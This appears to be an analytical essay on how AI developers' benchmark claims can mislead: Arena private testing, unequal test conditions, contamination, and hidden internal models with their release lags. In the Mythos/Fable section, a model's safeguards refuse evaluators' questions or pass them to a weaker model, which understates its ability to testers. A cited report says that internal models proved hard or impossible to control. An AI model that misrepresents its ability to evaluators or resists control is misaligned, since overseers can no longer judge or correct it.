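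In its first public response, LMArena said it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. Willison wanted a footnote for each top model listing how many variants its developer had tried and how they had scored.

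### Access to Arena's data

Private tests also give developers data. Each time a model appears in a matchup, its developer can see a user's request and may be able to train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of these data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On the busiest days in their sample, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of matchups. The highest figure for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of these models.

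To find out how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copy trained on 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one trained on 70% won 49.9%. The Arena data didn't improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

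LMArena objected that the result doesn't directly measure human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed test on which another AI model picks the winners. The researchers defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. But that correlation comes from models in general and could be weaker for one that a developer has trained on this kind of request. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data raises Arena ratings, but it doesn't show by how many points. Some requests do recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

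The site was also dropping older models without announcing it. Its official list had 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. This can distort the remaining models' ratings. In a simulation with four models, visitors' requests gradually shifted from one kind of task to another, and removing one model halfway through gave a completely different final ranking. The retired model's old results still counted, although they came from an earlier mix of tasks. In a second simulation, four of seven models were ranked in the wrong places when too few pairs had been compared. Errors like these could help or hurt any developer, but open models were somewhat more likely to be retired.

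Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025 it began to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the site had collected 2,000 new votes after the release (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models and every vote behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site was marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model had enough new votes.

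New votes reduce the inflation that comes from luck. Three-fifths of it remains if Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 from the private test, and none remains if Arena discards the old votes. Either way, the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the variant that voters like most. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants with no fixed limit, and Arena promises to share the results of anonymous tests privately with the developer.

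A company can select benchmarks in the same way. If two equally good models are compared on twelve benchmarks, each will win about six. Each developer can then publish a table showing only the benchmarks its model won, and every number in both tables will be correct.

### Different test conditions

A model's score also depends on how the tester asks the questions and how many attempts the model gets. In December 2023, Google's launch page for Gemini Ultra listed MMLU scores of 90.0% for Gemini and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had answered each question after seeing five worked examples, which was the usual method. Gemini had written 32 step-by-step answers to each question. The tester counted the most common answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely answer.

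Google's technical report also compared the models under matching conditions:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Single most likely answer, without step-by-step reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| Most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 points |
| Most common of 32, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 points |

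GPT-4 was ahead under three of the four methods, and Google's headline used the fourth. The launch page named both methods it used and the report contained the other results, so this wasn't deception by the test above. But the page compared Gemini's score under its best method with GPT-4's score under a different one, which made a 2.7-point lead look like 3.6 points, and most people who saw the headline probably didn't read the report.

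In February 2025 xAI published a chart that gave Grok 3 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 86.5%. xAI had given Grok 3 64 attempts at each problem and counted its most common answer, while OpenAI's model had only one attempt. Taking the most common answer can raise a score a great deal. If a model finds the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right one will usually be the most common. With one attempt Grok 3 scored 77.3%, which put it about 9 points behind OpenAI's model instead of about 7 ahead.

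OpenAI employees complained that xAI had left out their model's score with 64 attempts. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, answered that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts, however, compared OpenAI's own models with each other. A score from 64 attempts is a good measure of what a model can do when cost doesn't matter, but it was a mistake to compare it with a rival's single-attempt score and treat the difference as a lead.

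Developers still often compare models under unequal conditions, sometimes because they have no alternative. Anthropic could test GPT-6.2 Astra only at its public settings, so part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead on Anthropic's own index may come from the settings, and outsiders can't tell how much.

### Testing one model and releasing another

Meta's use of Arena in April 2025 is harder to excuse. In its launch post for Llama 4, Meta said that Maverick, the mid-sized model, had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, and cited an Arena score of 1417. That score came from "an experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Arena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

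The fall from second place to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, even on Arena's own scale. The Decoder cautioned that the differences in score between models were often marginal. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta was presenting Maverick as better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many well-known benchmarks, so the fall still mattered commercially.

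Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that the one it entered in LMArena was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta hadn't said that the results didn't apply to the model it was giving away. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters.

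Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a rival company and had little reason to be kind, but his testimony is unusually direct. Together with the Arena entry, it puts Llama 4 closer to deception than Google's or xAI's charts. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the more serious accusation that the company had trained models on the benchmarks themselves, saying it would never do that.

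Arena now has a rule meant to close this loophole. A developer whose model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the leaderboard and public versions are identical. Arena will remove the score if they differ.

A released model can also differ from the one tested months earlier. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, when no other model had reached 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released version and got about 10%.

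Epoch AI offered several possible explanations for the difference between its score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have let the model think for longer or given it better tools, and it had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, from a more modest setting, which was close to Epoch AI's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles before the release, confirmed that the public version was a different model. OpenAI staff said they had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use.

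OpenAI may still have reported its December result honestly. But customers never got to use a model with the lead that people remembered, 25% against 2%. That comparison also set a model four months from release against models that rivals were already selling. A company that announces early can appear to be ahead simply because its competitors' unfinished models are still secret.

Safeguards created a new version of this problem in 2026. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable refused some of their questions and passed others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time. Scores from such tests understate what Mythos can do, while a score for Mythos itself would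 overstate what Fable customers get. Anthropic had installed the safeguards to prevent misuse, and misleading testers was a side effect. As a result, two people can both report a score for "Anthropic's best model" after testing different systems.

### Training on the test

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, when a developer collecting text from the web picks up a benchmark that someone posted online. Removing exact copies is fairly easy, but translations, paraphrases and discussions of the answers are much harder to find.

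One way to detect contamination is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare models' scores on the two. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned over a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Scores tended to drop further for models that were better at reproducing the text of the old questions, which suggests that these models had memorised some of it. The strongest models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

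Contamination can therefore also make a lead look smaller than it is, if the followers' models are more contaminated than the leader's. This may partly explain why open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without showing it any of the test questions. They can add training examples that resemble the test, generate thousands of similar exercises, or keep adjusting the training mixture until the score rises. It is hard to say when this becomes improper, because a company that wants a better programming assistant should train it on programming problems, and that should raise its score on programming benchmarks. The score becomes misleading when it rises without an improvement in ability, as in the Cohere experiment, where training on Arena requests raised the ArenaHard result but no other result the researchers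 reported.

Keeping the questions secret helps only if the developers can't see them. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but few people knew this when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch held back a separate set of problems as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity its rivals lacked, and readers of the December comparison should have been told about it.

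Secret questions can also leak during testing, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Some evaluators withheld their questions from Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic changed its policy on keeping customers' data, so they have no result for that model.

### Tests designed by the seller

Developers dissatisfied with public benchmarks sometimes build their own. In a December 2025 interview with Sources, Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's AI chief, said of the public ones, "None of these benchmarks are real" (*Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, 2025). He thought a proper comparison would require every developer to train its models on the same data and test them on questions that no developer had seen.

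A year later Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo with results on three of Amazon's own tests, drawn from work across its businesses. Amazon had kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, so it believed they were the most objective measure of how the model would do on customers' problems. Ergo came first among the open-weight models on all three. Amazon also published results on nine public benchmarks, where Ergo came first on only one and Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the other eight.

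| Coding test | Made by | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Code Quality | Amazon | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | others | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | others | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | others | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | others | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |

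Amazon's explanation could be right. If Kimi's developer had tuned its model to the public benchmarks, a test that neither model had seen would be more accurate and would also make Ergo look better. Amazon's tests also don't favor Ergo against every competitor. Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5 by three points on the public DeepSWE test but trails it by 20 on Amazon's AI SWE, a result Amazon would have left out if it only wanted to look good.

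A test can still favor a developer's own model when the exact tasks are kept out of training. Amazon's engineers know what kind of work the company does, how its code looks and what its reviewers consider good, and they may have built a model that suits all three without showing it a test question. Amazon also ran the rival models on these tests itself. A developer knows the best settings for its own model and has less reason to look for the best settings for a rival's. Outsiders can't check either possibility while the tasks stay private, but publishing them would ruin the test.

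A developer can also make its lead look larger by choosing which competitors to include. Amazon says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks the company reports. This is true, and useful to a customer who wants an American model, but the comparison leaves out Kimi, which is Chinese. The Agent Arena Index, an outside ranking of models on agent tasks, also had Ergo first among American open-weight models, four points ahead of the runner-up. The same index placed Ergo fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall, which EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported in the article but not in the headline.

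## How can a lead stay hidden?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people judged the company by the GPT-3.5 model behind it. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 three months earlier, but the public did not learn how good GPT-4 was until March 2023.

Anthropic also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the best public models had come closer to it. Ranking AI companies by their chatbots at the end of 2022 would have put OpenAI first and left Anthropic out. OpenAI may well have been ahead, since it had GPT-4, but its products were poor evidence of that because neither company was offering its best model.

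### What outsiders learned in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Outsiders therefore knew that Anthropic had a better model than it offered the public, but they disagreed about how much better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the figure in its title from the model's jump on Anthropic's own capability index. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates on Epoch AI's index put the model on the existing trend. Anthropic may tune its models more to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its figure. Mythos Preview was also reportedly larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so part of the jump may have been a one-off gain from size.

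Neither figure could settle who was ahead, because the other companies' internal models stayed secret. A few evaluators knew more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, but each company decided which of its private information METR could publish.

OpenAI showed what one of its unreleased models could do on 6 October, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had produced (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and most results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. That is a modest amount, so the results probably owe more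 to a better model than to more computing.

If each family of problems counts as one, OpenAI's internal model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Measuring its lead over OpenAI's best public model would require giving the public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power. The internal model would be far ahead if the public one made progress on 1%, but the two would be close if it made progress on 7%. Even a large gap would cover only mathematics and only OpenAI's own models.

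In August an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros of a certain function satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic added in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. About three months later, in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof made with an unreleased Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published millions of lines of code that let a computer check it.

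The progress between August and November could have come from a stronger model, more computing power or a better idea from the people involved. Alpöge called the timing of the announcement "horrible" but could not bear to wait any longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). A demonstration like this gives only the latest date by which a company had an ability, and the company may have had it for months before then.

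The proof doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI had announced in September that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Nobody knows how to compare the difficulty of the two problems, and companies rarely publish a list of the problems their models failed to solve.

Four days after the Riemann story broke, Axios published the broadest account of hidden models so far, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

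The number of sources makes it very likely that a substantial gap exists at both companies. But Mills gives no measurements, and employees who are alarmed about a model are more likely to talk to a reporter than employees who find it unremarkable. On Anthropic's index, its newest internal model is about 7 points above Claude Fable 5.2, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. The scales aren't identical, and Mills's sources may have had other models in mind, but "far more powerful" could describe a difference of about that size. Because the sources described a gap at both companies, the article doesn't establish which one is ahead.

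### How large is the gap?

An estimate from September 2026 put the usual release lag at two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a new base model, one pretrained from scratch. The table shows the capability gaps these lags would produce at Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, and at two and four times that rate.

| Release lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year | Gap at 56 points a year |
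|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

Outsiders can check such figures against data only for Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave the team scores for released and unreleased models, and METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the best internal model with the best public model on that chart for every day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's index.

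Converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same index rise. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 149, and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 179. That is about 19 points a year, which would make 5 points worth about three months. If progress has recently been closer to 28 points a year, 5 points are worth about two months. Both figures fall within the September estimate for new base models.

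The gap on a particular day can be much larger or smaller than the average. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each 6 points better than the last, and releases it two months later. The gap is 6 points for two months and then zero for one month, so it averages 4. Multiplying the yearly gain of 24 points by the two-month delay gives the same average. The current 7-point gap at Anthropic therefore doesn't have to mean that the company is holding models back for longer than it did in the summer, since any gap measured just after a new internal model arrives will be large.

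Leaving out internal models can also hide a change in the speed of progress. Mowshowitz noted that with only Anthropic's public models on the chart, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to believe, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

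A company can also have a hidden advantage even when the public uses the same model as its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. Safeguards can also widen the gap. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its index went to an older, weaker model. Anyone using Mythos 5 would have had the stronger model for those tasks too.

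### Why developers hold models back

Safety checks take time. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR ten business days to test the model through an interface (METR, 2026). METR also studied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed an employee. Two weeks is a large part of a release lag of two to six weeks, although a company can do other work in the meantime. Building the safeguards may take longer than testing the model.

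Unfinished safeguards often delay a model's release but not the company's own use of it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written about AI-driven research with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that companies often run internal models before deploying internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If a company waited for the same checks before using a model itself, the checks would slow the company down but would not create a gap between what its staff and the public can use.

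Some critics doubt that safety is the real reason for withholding a model. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a post on Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that Anthropic won publicity by calling Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it. The post compares this to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, when several of Anthropic's later founders worked there. But a company that needed a few months to build safeguards would also have withheld the model and then released it with guardrails, so the sequence of events doesn't show whether safety was the real reason. Withholding a product also reduces sales, even if it brings attention.

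Selling access to a model requires chips, which are scarce. If a new model needs five times as much computing per answer as the old one, the same chips can serve only a fifth as many requests. A company may then prefer to use the larger model for its own research and sell a smaller one. This could be partly why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, if reports about its size are right.

Launching a product also takes work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists user interfaces, secure installations at cloud companies, public relations and legal review. A public model also needs extra training for tasks that research staff don't need it to do, such as designing slides or making animated videos.

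Governments can hold models back too. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had to restrict Fable 5 because US officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it helped attackers no more than other public models did. The administration wanted a fix before the model returned. *AI #173* argued that no fix was possible, since a model that can write secure code necessarily understands how to attack it. Fable returned on 30 June. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 around the same time and made it generally available in July, as *AI #176 Part 2* noted. Counting the weeks when the public had no Fable raises Brinton's average gap from about 5 points to 5.4. That increase comes from the public losing a model and doesn't require any improvement in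 Anthropic's internal models.

### Copying by rivals

A company may also keep a model private so that its rivals can't copy it. Rivals can copy a model without stealing any files by using *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match these probabilities, by adjusting it to minimise

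loss = − sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on these probabilities teaches the student more than training on the finished text would, because they also show which other words were likely.

A rival with an ordinary account usually sees only the text. It can send the teacher a very large number of questions, discard the answers it can tell are wrong, and train the student to reproduce the rest. In the formula, the token the teacher picked then counts as having a probability of 1, and every other token 0.

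In its 2025 paper on the model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how well a model can learn from text written by another model. It trained a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with the much larger R1. This model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek used extensive reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek had access to R1's full written reasoning, but leading US companies now usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, which leaves rivals less to copy.

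The student model learns best on the kinds of questions the rival asked, so distillation tends to narrow a gap without closing it. Companies also routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

A rival can't distil a model it can't use, so a release delayed by two months delays the copies by two months as well. This means that open-weight models are further behind than the estimates based on public models suggest. If the best ones trail the best public models by four months, and those trail the best internal models by two, the total is six. (This assumes that the developers of open-weight models release them promptly.)

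Rivals can learn from a company's methods as well as its outputs, so a company that hides a lead to avoid helping them also has to hide the evidence that would prove the lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. The company said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

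### Will the gap grow?

In an essay published on 2 December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a lead will stay hidden as AI takes over more of the work of developing the next AI. Patel reasons that releasing the best model will have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for the leading company. The essay also proposes a rule linking internal use to public release. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

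When progress speeds up, the same delay necessarily hides a larger difference in capability. Whether progress is speeding up is an empirical question. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even at 1.4 times the earlier pace, a two-month delay hides 40% more progress than it used to.

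Patel also expects the delay to get longer, because preparing a release takes effort that the company could spend on research. So far, though, delays have become shorter. The first Claude came out after about a year, o1 after about ten months and GPT-4 after about seven, compared with one to three months for new base models in September 2026. These delays aren't all measured from the same stage of development, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Companies can reuse much of the release work, such as filters, interfaces and cloud arrangements, for the next model, which is probably why updates come out faster than new base models. AI can also do a growing share of this work.

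There are signs that the trend could reverse. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work, but delaying pretraining holds up access for staff as well as the public, so it doesn't widen the gap between them.

Another premise is that the public and the government will punish companies for releasing stronger models but leave them alone if they use the models privately. Patel thinks AI may be able to do some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two, and that each release would then look like a threat to more workers. The restrictions on Fable show that the government can and will interfere with a release. But it seems doubtful that private use would be left alone. Mills's article about private models caused alarm because the companies were using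 them out of public view, and a government that can stop a release could also regulate internal use.

The last premise is that companies need their customers less and less. Patel's evidence, reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), comes from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. If so, internal use grew at least 4.5-fold relative to customers' use. The fund also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and internal use.

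The growth in internal use is more striking than the 70% figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. That is also about 70%, and OpenAI went on to release one model after another. A company can use most of its chips for research and still depend on customers to pay for them. Investors might cover Anthropic's bills of nearly $10 billion a quarter for a while if they expected an enormous reward later, but they wouldn't see the products that usually reassure them.

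Competition is the strongest commercial reason to release. The best public model now tends to stay the best for weeks or a few months, so a company that stopped releasing would soon be selling the second-best product. This pressure is weaker when rivals are far behind. A company six months ahead could release a four-month-old model and still have the best product on the market, while outsiders would see a lead of only two months. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for a company with a large lead, which is also the case where a hidden model would matter most.

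Companies might also find a way to earn money from a model without releasing it. Some people told Mills that companies could keep their best models internal and sell products built on them for science, business and other fields. Neither rivals nor testers would then be able to use the models directly.

On present evidence, the gap in capability will probably grow if progress keeps speeding up, even if the delays stay the same. The prediction that delays will get longer rests mainly on incentives that have not yet outweighed competition.

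### Delay or failure?

From the outside, a company that is holding back a strong model can look much like one whose training run has failed. Both keep selling their existing model, fall on public leaderboards as rivals release new ones, and have reasons to say that something exciting is on the way.

Outsiders can infer less from a company's long silence if companies with good models often stay silent too. Suppose a stalled company always goes six months without a major release, and a company with a strong new model does so a quarter of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after six months of silence, put the chance of a stall at 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. If companies with strong models stayed silent that long three-quarters of the time, the chance would be only 57%. So if Patel is right about the trend, release dates will become worse evidence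 of who is ahead.

A proof that a computer can check is useful evidence because it is almost impossible to fake, and it rules out a complete stall, at least in mathematics. Accidents are also useful because companies don't choose them. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. But a company with a hidden lead may avoid giving any demonstrations, so the lack of a proof or an accident is only weak evidence against one.

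Claude 3.5 Opus shows how long the uncertainty can last. Anthropic had said it would release the model in 2024. In November of that year it removed the promise from its website, and a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to list only available models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company still planned to release the model but would not give a date. Some outsiders concluded that the training had gone badly. Others believed a rumour that Anthropic had a good model and was using it privately to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 Amodei denied that any larger model had been used to train Sonnet. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and his denial left open whether the company had finished it.

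## What do insiders know, and how well can they judge their rivals?

Staff at a frontier AI company have far better information than the public about their own models. Anthropic's researchers, for example, knew what had happened to Claude 3.5 Opus while people outside the company were exchanging rumours. But judging who is ahead also requires information about rivals' internal models, and staff know surprisingly little about those.

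### What staff can see

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what a company knows about itself. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists the data Anthropic offered: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power each used, benchmark scores of internal models, estimates of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts of a future model's results. Staff also know which training runs failed and when they could start using a model. Anthropic's chart of how much code its staff write marks Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release.

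Staff know much less about rivals than about their own company. They can test a competitor's public model as any customer can, and can use private tests the competitor has never seen. They read its papers, although leading companies now publish few details of their training methods. They also hire its people. California law bans most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can go straight from one company to another, but may not take trade secrets. What new hires know about their old company soon goes out of date. If that company finishes a new model every three months, someone who left six months ago has missed two.

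The rest is leaks and rumour. In late 2025 the news site The Information reported on two unreleased OpenAI models, code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic, and followers of AI news disagreed about which had become GPT-5.2. Prominent insiders listen to rumours too. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs a competing company, mentioned a rumour that Google had found a better way to pretrain Gemini 3.

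Knowing one company's model precisely removes only part of the uncertainty in comparing it with a rival's. Suppose an employee knows the level of their own company's best model to within 1 index point and can guess a rival's to within 5. If the errors are independent, the error in the gap is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 points. An outsider who is unsure by 5 points about each company has an error of about 7.1. Nearly all of the employee's error comes from estimating the rival's model, so more data about their own would barely reduce it.

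Staff can also systematically overestimate their company's lead by comparing their own internal model with a rival's public one. If two companies are level, and each has an internal model 5 points better than its public one (about the average gap at Anthropic in 2026), staff at both could conclude that they are 5 points ahead. Experienced researchers presumably allow for this, but they have to guess how much to subtract. Staff are also biased in the other direction, because they see all of their own company's failed runs and hear mostly about their rivals' successes.

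### What pretraining loss measures

Some internal data became public in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. To measure loss, a developer takes text that the model hasn't trained on and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1 / number of tokens) × sum over all tokens of ln(probability given to the actual token)

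If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, their individual losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the overall loss would be the average, 1.03. Confident wrong guesses therefore raise the loss sharply. The tutorial *Evaluation* explains that perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

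overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of OpenAI's figures. The table adds the losses already mentioned for o3 and GPT-4.5 and converts them all, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to bad guesses than an ordinary average does.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
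|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The models are far apart in usefulness, but the differences look tiny because much of any text is easy to predict and the difficult tokens, such as the next step of an argument, affect the average only slightly.

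### OpenAI's curve and the doubts about it

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards and an internal one. The test text comes from the company's own code. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because competitors would see OpenAI's position more clearly. He thought the need for shared safety measures, which might include loss-based limits on training, outweighed that concern.

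Cotra and Denain found a roughly sevenfold acceleration in these data by fitting two straight lines to the chart, with a break in February 2026. They left the internal model out of the fit. The pace greatly affects what a rival should expect. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, but nearly three years at the earlier rate of 0.022.

The factor of seven is quite uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Few of the models come after the break. OpenAI acknowledged that its set of test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible.

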